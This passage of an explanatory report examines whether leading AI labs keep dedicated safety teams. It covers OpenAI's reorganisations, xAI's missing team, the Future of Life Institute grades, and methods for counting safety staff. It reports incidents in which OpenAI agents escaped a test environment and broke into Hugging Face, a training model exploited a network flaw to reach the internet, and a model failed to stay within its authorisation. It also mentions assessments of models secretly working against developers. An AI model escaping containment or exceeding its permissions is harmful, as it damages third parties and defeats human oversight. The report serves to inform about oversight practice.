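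On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement verbatim. The Next Web, which had based its article on the *Financial Times* report, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

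Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, with a different senior person leading each. Neither suggests that the company stopped testing for these dangers, and nobody seems to have lost a job over the change. The Next Web also reported that Scandinaro had stayed at OpenAI and now worked on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI did not mention him in its statement, but it listed AI self-improvement as one of the three subjects, so he may well lead that part.

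The *Financial Times* and OpenAI disagree about whether what remains is a team. According to the *Financial Times*, the specialists belong to other teams, which share the Preparedness duties. OpenAI says the specialists all report to one head of safety, which sounds more like a single department with three branches. The difference matters because somebody has to put the results together, and nobody had that job after the forty people in the earlier example were reassigned. If OpenAI's description is accurate, Jain is in a position to do it.

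Jain is not a full substitute for a head of Preparedness, because catastrophic risk was Scandinaro's whole job and Jain also runs the rest of the safety organisation. In July she held her post only on an interim basis, though the spokesperson in August called her simply "our head of safety". A warning about a new model now goes from a subject lead to Jain and then to Glaese, each of whom has other work, before it reaches the top of the company.

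OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by naming the current head of Preparedness. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists that post, so either someone holds it or the document is out of date. It would also help to know whether the specialists still spend most of their time on catastrophic risks, and who combines their findings into the report that goes to the Safety Advisory Group. The Preparedness Framework does not name a group for that job, so OpenAI could have broken up the team without amending its policy.

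On the evidence so far, the *Financial Times* was probably right that OpenAI had lost a self-contained team with its own head, and OpenAI was probably right that the team's members still work on the same risks within a safety organisation. Even if the newspaper was right on every point, OpenAI kept a dedicated safety team, Safety Systems.

### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

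The timing does not prove a causal link between the attack and that month's reorganisations. Wired reported the move of safety into research the day before the attack began, so the move can't have been a response to it. One day is also too short for a new reporting line to have weakened the controls that failed. Preparedness reportedly ended about two weeks after the attack, but OpenAI has never connected the two. Both sides in the dispute agree that the team still existed when the agents got out. Having a dedicated team did not prevent OpenAI's worst known containment failure, although a company without one might have had it sooner or taken longer to understand it.

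After the attack, outside experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the rogue agents might have reached the "Critical" level of risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Part of the Preparedness team's job had been to inform decisions about whether a model was at that level.

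### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI then paused work several times. In early August, when it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter controls. On 18 August, the day it denied having disbanded Preparedness, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this part of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

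A second incident followed on 20 September. A model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's account. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

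In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are the best answer to Leike, who told the *Financial Times* in August that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of shiny products, much as he had said on leaving in 2024. He now works for a competitor and has not seen inside OpenAI for two years. A company that ignored safety would not have given up 11 days of training on its best models, or a finished product a few weeks before its release. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in November that the company had lost ground to its rivals because of the September pause. They used this to argue for common industry standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence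 to preserve human control* (2026).

Some of these pauses are better evidence than others, however. Those in August came after agents had broken into another company, and the one in September came after a model had got onto the internet. Almost any management would have stopped to repair the controls. The shelved release is stronger evidence because tests found the fault before the public had the model, and the company acted on the result. It is not publicly known who asked for the delay in any of these cases, and The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. The record shows that OpenAI's leaders will halt work when they are worried enough, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether a safety team could make them do so.

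David Robinson's criticism is harder to dismiss than Leike's because he worked at OpenAI until 2026. He spent three and a half years there and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October, he argued that the company rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little room for care, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough backup systems that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson thought the problem was the culture rather than a missing rule, and a reorganisation would not fix that either. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

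OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, had already proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that operators in aviation and nuclear power have to make, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now. If OpenAI keeps to the plan, it will need people who can write such arguments during training as well as before a release.

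### Three dismissals and four outside assessors

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He replied, in substance, that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

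OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. They said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not say what the breach was. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, but outsiders can't tell which account is true without them.

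Whichever account is true, safety researchers who talk to outside investigators as part of their work now know that three colleagues lost their jobs after doing so, and that OpenAI has not publicly explained what was and wasn't allowed. Some will be more careful about what they pass on, which could weaken safety work at OpenAI even if its teams stay the same.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it has not done so. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company's labs. METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards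 would catch them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get access to unfinished models, source code and training data, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

OpenAI was under pressure to do this. It had promised independent assessments in an agreement with the White House, and in the same week California sued it, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture of putting growth before safety. No court has tested those claims yet. Outside assessors have become more valuable since the dismissals, because they can say things that employees might now hesitate to say. But they can't replace the company's own safety staff, because much of their work is checking what those staff do. Transluce's task, for instance, is to look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs itself.

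## Which leading developers have little or no safety team?

Some leading developers have no dedicated safety team, and a few have published nothing to show that anyone there works mainly on safety. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is the clearest case because its owner defends not having a team. Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China are harder to judge because neither publishes much about its staff. Meta broke up a safety team in 2023 and now has another. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times but has always employed safety staff.

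### xAI

Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and within two weeks at least 11 engineers and two co-founders had said they were leaving xAI (Ha 2026, *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*). When The Verge asked former employees why, one said safety was "a dead org" at the company (*What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). Another said there was no safety at all, in either the image model or the chatbot. Futurism's *Safety Last* adds that the second employee thought Musk was deliberately making Grok "more unhinged" because he equates safety with censorship.

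Both sources are anonymous former employees. At least one had left before the February departures, Ha notes, and may not have known how things stood by then. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring to make the company faster, in which it "had to part with some people". People who lost their jobs that way might well speak harshly of their old employer.

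Musk did not deny that xAI lacked a safety team. He replied that safety was everyone's job, that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety team either, and that a separate department would be a powerless fake meant to calm outsiders. So he and the former employees seem to agree that xAI has no dedicated team, but disagree about whether its engineers do the safety work anyway. Even on Musk's account, it is doubtful that xAI has embedded safety staff in the sense used here, because they would need to spend most of their time on safety, and it may be only a small part of everyone's job.

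xAI did once have people in charge of safety. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, described the co-founder Jimmy Ba as having led the company's research and safety efforts. He announced on 10 February that he was leaving, which meant that half of the 12 founders had gone. Norman Mu, who had worked on safety at xAI, left as well, and press reports put the safety team at two or three people. A team that small can disappear through a couple of resignations without anybody deciding to close it. Ba gave no sign that he was leaving over safety. He thanked Musk, and Nolan found the exact reasons for the departures unclear.

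Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was failing to prioritise safety as it developed Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim now runs an AI safety think tank. These are only allegations, and he has money and a reputation at stake. If his claims are true, safety concerns were unwelcome at xAI months before the staff departures of early 2026.

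### How xAI broke its own policy

In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy called the Risk Management Framework, and soon violated it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out the violation and accused xAI of trying to break the policy quietly. The Information reported the violation, based on company documents, in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. That law requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, so a similar breach could now have legal consequences.

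The framework makes such a breach easier, because it doesn't identify who decides whether to release a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found no advisory, audit or oversight body in the framework. xAI relies instead on "risk owners", employees each responsible for reducing particular risks. The framework also allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

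Suppose the risk owner for cyberattacks sees a test score above the limit two days before a launch. The framework names no committee that this person could take the result to, and the manager who wants the launch can reply that the benefits outweigh the risks. An outsider publicly raised the alarm about Grok Code Fast 1. It is not publicly known whether somebody at the company had already objected and lost the argument, or whether nobody there had compared the model with the policy.

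### xAI under SpaceX

The known changes since the acquisition do little to address the shortage of safety staff. In June 2026 Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite business, took over the group that trains Grok in subjects such as finance and science. Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) says he manages hundreds of experts. Their job is to make Grok better at those subjects, so they don't count as safety staff.

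Some safety work does go on. After users flooded X, Musk's social network, with sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent, xAI said it had changed the chatbot to block them, though Nolan notes that this came after some delay. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports safety improvements in Grok 4.7, which SpaceX released in September. Ordinary product engineers could have built these protections without a dedicated safety team.

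In July, the Future of Life Institute similarly reported no evidence of a "meaningful safety team" at xAI and told the company to build a substantial one. For the first time since the institute's index began, xAI did not answer its survey. On this evidence, xAI had a small safety team, lost it, and had no dedicated one in mid-2026. Whether anyone there still works mainly on safety is disputed.

### What a failing grade means

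xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F in the index, which is easily misread as a finding that they have no safety staff. To produce the grades, the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered it. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades within each of six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms, and averaged the six results into an overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

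| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade for safety frameworks | Technical safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | 9 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | 4 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0 |

Only one of the index's 37 indicators, Risk Governance, deals directly with who does the safety work. It covers who decides on releases, who advises them, who audits the process and what the company discloses. The safety team is a single entry in it, under culture. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked. With equal weights within each area, Risk Governance would have made up about 4% of the overall score (a quarter of one sixth), so a company could add 50 safety researchers and barely change its grade.

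A few other indicators give indirect evidence. Published safety papers show that a company employs people who do such research and lets them publish it. Plans to monitor how staff use new models internally imply that someone will review the logs. Most of the other indicators, such as watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy, military contracts and scores on safety benchmarks, have little to do with staffing. Another of these is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, a decision that even an excellent safety team might have no influence over.

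Safety framework grades do not always match safety staffing. xAI received a D and Z.ai a D−, although Z.ai named a safety team and the institute found no meaningful one at xAI. Of the two, only xAI had published a framework.

A blank entry also doesn't prove that a company has no team. Google DeepMind's entry lists no safety team under Risk Governance, yet the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is among the best documented in the industry. The Future of Life Institute warns that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice, and it cannot check what companies say about themselves. Its entries can also go out of date quickly. The entry for OpenAI names Johannes Heidecke as a leader of the company's safety teams, but he left that summer.

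### Meta

In 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into the group that built its generative AI products. It later formed another team.

Meta has since reorganised its AI work around Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a division it created in 2025. When the Future of Life Institute asked for the names of its technical safety teams, Meta gave two, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the AI Security Team. The first could be one group or three, since its name covers dangerous-capability evaluations, attacks on the company's own models and alignment research. Meta did not say how many people work in either team. It has published nine technical safety papers since 2023, three of them in the first five months of 2026, so at least some staff are doing safety research.

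Its safety framework, which Meta revised in April 2026, is more specific about the people in charge than about the teams. A Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for carrying out the risk assessments and for the reports that follow. This person works under the Chief AI Officer, who must provide enough staff, money and computing power for the job. A release under the framework goes roughly like this:

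1. The research or product team reviews the assessment of the risks that remain after safeguards, with reviewers from other fields if necessary.
2. The Chief AI Officer or the Director asks for more tests, asks for stronger protections or accepts the result.
3. The model goes out with the Chief AI Officer's approval.
4. Meta publishes a preparedness report on the risks, the test results, the protections and its reasons for going ahead.

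For Muse Spark, its spring 2026 model, Meta published a safety and preparedness report and gave outside evaluators several versions to test in advance. It has promised such a report for every frontier release, which makes the safety team harder to abolish because somebody has to write the reports. These are real improvements for a company that broke up its responsible-AI team less than three years earlier. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous index to fourth.

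Meta's alignment team, like Anthropic's safety staff, now has to argue for a halt without a firm rule to support it. Meta's instruction for a model that reaches the critical level of danger changed from "Stop" in its earlier framework to "Develop with Mitigations" in the new one. At the next level down, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The new framework describes no internal or external audit, and it does not explain what the board could do about a release it disliked.

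Employees who object have limited options too. Meta is writing a procedure for reporting dangers and breaches of the framework, including anonymously. The reports will go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, and employees are most likely to be complaining about decisions made by the last two. The experts who graded Meta for the Future of Life Institute also criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even so, Meta had a named safety team in June 2026, and its position differs from xAI's.

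### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have all signed a Chinese industry pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It calls for each company to appoint a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams to assess risks. This is a more direct promise to have a team than Anthropic makes in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which guarantees only one officer. But signing the pledge doesn't show that a company has such a team. None of the three has published a framework of its own, and one of the experts consulted by the Future of Life Institute dismissed such pledges as generic.

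Chinese law is better evidence that these companies employ people to work on safety. Its rules on generative AI require companies to register their algorithms, assess the security of a service before launch and label AI-generated content. A national standard sets out how to do the assessment. It is nominally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance with the binding rules. The authorities can impose penalties of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover and can suspend a service. A developer with a public chatbot in China therefore needs people who can prepare the assessment and adjust what the model refuses to answer.

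These rules give a company much less reason to hire alignment researchers. No binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks, such as a model that helps build a weapon or escapes its developers' control. A company could satisfy regulators with a safeguards team and a few compliance officers.

Z.ai seems to have built a team of roughly that kind. It told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff and works on immediate product safety, including preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and building filters. It was the only company in the survey to give a number. Z.ai also reported that it logs how its staff use its models, has a named commander for emergencies and held at least one live drill in the past year. It says it has formal procedures for the risks of cyberattacks and scheming (a model hiding its real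 aims) when it uses models internally, so its safety work may extend beyond product safety. Nobody outside the company has verified these answers. If they are accurate, the Safety Center is a dedicated safety team, although it does mainly one of the four kinds of safety work.

Alibaba is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute describes two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen model-level team and one in Alibaba's security team. The experts gave the company some credit for having dedicated safety teams. But the first layer could be either a safety group within Qwen or just the developers who build the models, and the security team may mostly protect Alibaba's systems from intruders. Alibaba's answers to the survey might have settled the question, but it did not respond.

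There is better evidence that some of Alibaba's staff know about AI safety. The company has published four technical safety papers, and the experts praised its openness about its models' tendency to act against instructions. They also thought it had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. A cautious reading is that Alibaba has safety staff embedded in other teams, though it may have a dedicated safety team.

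There is no public evidence that DeepSeek has, or ever had, a dedicated safety team. It has published no framework, the institute counted no technical safety papers from it, and it did not answer the survey. It releases its models' weights and some versions from partway through training, which helps outside safety researchers but reveals nothing about any that DeepSeek employs. The legal duties make it likely that someone at the company handles product safety.

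Silence from DeepSeek is weaker evidence than silence from an American company would be, because outsiders might see much the same thing whether DeepSeek had ten safety researchers or none. The public learned about xAI because former employees spoke to journalists, one of them sued, and the owner argued back in public. China has no legal framework to protect whistleblowers, so a DeepSeek engineer worried about the lack of a safety team would take a greater risk by saying so.

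### Mistral and the companies outside the index

Mistral came last in the index. It has signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, which ask companies to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources for developing AI safely. It has not published a framework that shows how it does this. Like DeepSeek, it has published no technical safety papers and did not reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

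The evidence that Mistral has little or no safety team is somewhat stronger than the evidence about DeepSeek, because Mistral's leaders have made their attitude public. The institute found them more dismissive of frontier risk than the leaders of any other company it graded, and executives who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to pay for a team to study it. Mistral's poor results on safety benchmarks also suggest it lacks a team, but they are weaker evidence, since a company can have a safety team that does its job badly. Mistral most likely never formed a dedicated team, though it may well have engineers working on safety whom it has never mentioned.

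The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies, but not Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developer Moonshot. The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and whether they were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. A company's absence therefore doesn't indicate that it lacks a safety team. The institute cites Microsoft as an example of openness about internal whistleblowing, partly because such companies publish yearly figures on it. This openness might help outsiders notice trouble inside a safety team, but it doesn't show how Microsoft organises one.

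Forecasts need to distinguish companies that dropped their safety teams from those that never had one. An estimate of how often labs give up their safety teams should include xAI and Meta in 2023, but not Mistral or DeepSeek. All four are relevant to whether any developer lacks a team. Whether any of them settles the Metaculus question depends on its definition of a leading lab.

| Company | Status | Evidence | Date |
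|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No dedicated team, after losing a small one; disputed whether anyone works mainly on safety | Two former employees, Musk's reply and the Future of Life Institute's assessment | February to July 2026 |
| Meta | Named team; broke up an earlier one in 2023 | Its survey answer and its April 2026 framework | June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Named team, mainly for product safety | Its survey answer, which gives more than ten technical staff | June 2026 |
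| Alibaba | Embedded staff; dedicated team possible | Safety work in two parts of the company and four technical papers | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No public evidence of a team or embedded staff; probably some compliance staff | A signed pledge to set up teams, but no framework, papers or survey answer | June 2026 |
| Mistral | No public evidence of a team or embedded staff; probably never formed a team | No framework, papers or survey answer, and leaders who play down frontier risk | June 2026 |
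| Microsoft, Amazon, Moonshot | No verdict | Outside the index | June 2026 |

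## How many people work on safety, and how do outsiders count them?

When the Future of Life Institute asked developers about their safety teams, only Z.ai gave a number. For the other companies, outsiders have to estimate from staff profiles, former employees' recollections, published research and job adverts. Estimates for the same company can differ by a factor of three, mostly because outsiders disagree about who counts as safety staff.

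### One lab, 2% or 12%

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees. Forty do alignment research or test models for dangerous capabilities, which everyone would count as safety work. Another 90 work on safeguards and 50 on information security. Sixty product engineers spend about one day a week on safety, for instance fixing faults the testers found.

| Who counts as safety staff | People added | Total | Share of 2,000 |
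|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers and dangerous-capability testers | 40 | 40 | 2% |
| Safeguards staff as well | 90 | 130 | 6.5% |
| Security engineers as well | 50 | 180 | 9% |
| Part-time contributors as well | 60 | 240 | 12% |

A critic of the lab can truthfully quote 2%, and its press office can truthfully quote 12%. The definitions given earlier include safeguards in safety work but exclude information security. The 60 part-time contributors do the work of about 12 full-time people. Counting them as 12 brings the total to 142 people, or about 7% of the staff, though the first row is still the better figure for readers interested only in alignment and dangerous capabilities.

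Counters can also disagree about which employees to include in the total. If 600 of the 2,000 sell the product, a counter might leave them out because they don't help build models, and the range becomes 3% to 17%. The result can also depend on whether they count the lab or its parent company. When Google moved its 90 responsibility staff to global affairs, Google DeepMind had 90 fewer safety staff, but the number at Google as a whole didn't change.

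### Counting staff profiles

Olson (2026) suggested in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She had asked the big labs for staff figures. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column. That was about 3.4% of the four labs' combined staff of more than 11,000.

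Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety staff, closer to the third row of the table than to the first. It looked for people who keep AI tools secure as well as people who align them with human values. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty programs. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so it is odd to count them as full-time staff, and some of them probably don't belong among the 11,000 employees either. Excluding them would lower the share.

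But a search of public profiles also misses people. Many employees at these labs have titles such as "member of technical staff", which could describe an alignment researcher or someone who makes the next model faster. Glass.ai tried to identify the safety staff among them, but it could only have succeeded where a profile, web page or news article gave more detail about their work. Staff with no public profile are even harder to find.

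OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. The figure may well be too low, since a search for safety titles will miss many embedded staff. But if Anthropic knows that 119 is much too low, it must have a rough idea of the real number, and it could have settled the matter by publishing it.

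Olson thinks this secrecy suggests that safety is a lower priority than the labs claim. That may be so, but companies keep many staff figures private, and a lab might fear that its number would look small beside a rival's looser count.

Safety staff are probably a small minority at the four labs combined, even by a fairly broad definition and even if the 3.4% is too low. If Glass.ai found only half of them, the true share would be about 7%, and it would have to have missed two thirds for the share to reach 10%. The combined figure can't be applied to each lab separately, though. It includes both xAI, which reportedly has two or three safety staff, and Anthropic, which has 119. It also includes Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees, who make up more than a third of the four labs' total in some estimates, and some of them work on scientific problems that have little to do with Gemini.

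### Narrower counts

A 2025 estimate, which used a much stricter definition, put the number of people working full time on AI safety, in companies and everywhere else, at about 1,100. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical list had 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

This list has 85 people at those three companies, while Glass.ai counted 373 at the same three and xAI. xAI's small team explains very little of the gap, and growth in the half year between the two counts probably doesn't explain most of it. The field estimate included only teams working full time to advance technical safety or interpretability, and its author judged their size partly from their research agendas and publications, so it would miss most safeguards staff who publish nothing.

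Readers objected to the company figures in particular. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people on the list, and the author agreed that the numbers might be too low because both companies had been growing quickly. Another couldn't see why the policy list included Google DeepMind but left out its competitors' governance teams. The published list now shows ten policy staff each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but still has no policy entry for Anthropic. A third reader pointed out that the estimate counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses people who do the same work elsewhere. This is a serious problem for large AI companies, because most of their staff do other work and the counter has to guess whom to include.

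Former employees don't have to guess as much as outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the company had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff, with about 16 of roughly 30 people remaining in August 2024. Goldman names eight researchers who had left, in addition to Superalignment's two leaders, and these ten people account for much of the drop.

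Kokotajlo's figure covers what happened to one group of people, not the size of OpenAI's whole safety staff. It leaves out anyone the company hired to replace them and, as Goldman notes, those who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so for the last few months he relied on what he could learn from outside, including from friends who still worked there. His estimate is good evidence that OpenAI lost many of its specialists in long-term risk that year. But it is more than two years old, and it would be a mistake to use 16 as a figure for OpenAI's safety staff in 2026.

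### Counting publications

Research papers and blog posts have the advantage that anyone can check them. One analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which started in 2023. The analyst then used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst counted a title as safety research if its probability of being about safety was above 50%, and fitted a trend for each company.

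Anthropic's safety share fell in the years up to 2025, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The analyst concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The analyst acknowledged that this evidence was weak. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. A post on a company's front page also differs from an entry in an index of papers, and OpenAI seemed more selective than Anthropic about what it posted. The method gave every publication equal weight, whether it took a week or a year.

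A reader then found a problem that may undermine the result for Anthropic. The company publishes much of its alignment research on a separate site, which the analyst had apparently not searched. The reader listed 15 examples that appeared only there, including studies of lie detection and of whether models' written reasoning can be trusted. That is a large number compared with the sample of 86. If most of the missing posts are recent, Anthropic's safety share may have fallen much less than the analysis suggests, or not at all. The analyst accepted the criticism and planned a new version.

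Safety's share of a lab's publications also depends heavily on what the lab chooses to keep secret. Labs seldom publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but they are more willing to publish safety research. A lab could have 20 people on safety and 500 on making its next model more capable, and release more papers from the 20. Google DeepMind has the opposite problem, because it publishes many scientific papers that have nothing to do with Gemini, and these lower its safety share.

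Publications also reveal little about safety staff outside research. Someone who spends the year improving filters and banning accounts may never write a paper.

### Counting vacancies

Job adverts are public too, and they give some idea of where a company is heading. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles that leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. They found that sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

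Denain and Hutcheson give no share of job openings for safety, and it can't be worked out from the share for research. An alignment researcher would probably fall under research, but a safeguards engineer might fall under engineering and an account reviewer under operations. They found that OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 openings in total. By their shares, around 50 of those would have been in research, including any for alignment, and nearly 200 in sales.

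As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or not exist yet, and one advert can lead to ten hires or none. Resignations make vacancy counts even harder to interpret. If 14 safety researchers leave a lab and it advertises for 14 replacements, it will seem to be expanding its safety work, while a lab that has kept all its safety staff and needs no more will seem to have lost interest.

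The wording of job adverts can be more useful than their number. Google DeepMind's hiring notices for its alignment team named the team's leaders and described each group's work, which is better evidence of a standing team than a dozen openings with "safety" in the title.

### More people, a smaller share

Because so much of the hiring is in sales, a lab can add safety staff every year while their share of its workforce shrinks. Anthropic is probably an example. It had around 40 employees in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, as cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

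Even if all 40 people at Anthropic had worked on safety in 2022, Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff would be about three times as many, but it is only 2% of the total staff of 5,300. That percentage is too low for September, because it compares safety staff in March with total staff six months later, and Anthropic says the 119 was itself too low. But if half the company had worked on safety in 2022, it would now need 2,650 safety staff to keep that share, more than 20 times Glass.ai's estimate. The outside count is very unlikely to have been wrong by that much.

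Whether the falling share is a problem depends on the type of safety work. For alignment research, the number of good researchers matters more than their share, because problems such as supervising a model more capable than people don't get harder when the company hires in other departments. But attempts at misuse increase as a company adds customers and products, so a safeguards team that stays the same size will fall behind unless it can automate much of its work. The share may also affect how much influence safety staff have. In a company of 40, everyone is likely to know the alignment researchers, while in a company of 5,300 many managers will launch products without having met one. The specialists surveyed in 2023 strongly agreed that a significant fraction of a lab's employees should work on safety, but the statement they rated did not specify how large a fraction.

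### People without a team

A headcount can't show whether safety staff form a team. It would not have shown that the forty people in the earlier example were reassigned, and it would not settle the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team.

Headcount is also a poor guide to what a team can achieve. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. She also notes that one person was the main author of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's 84 pages of moral guidelines for the model. She offers both as examples of small efforts that bring companies a lot of good publicity. They also show how much a few people can do when the company gives them what they need and uses the result. At Superalignment, by contrast, hiring more researchers would only have spread scarce computing power across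 more people.

Safety staff's power over releases is even harder to judge from a headcount. A lab with 200 safety staff who can only advise may release a dangerous model sooner than a lab with 20 whose head of safety can block the release.

Headcounts are most informative when they are close to zero, as at xAI. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which is enough to show that the company has some, even if a few dozen were counted by mistake. But an outsider also needs to know who leads a lab's safety staff, and whom that person reports to, to tell whether they form a team.

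## Why would a lab drop its safety team or never form one?

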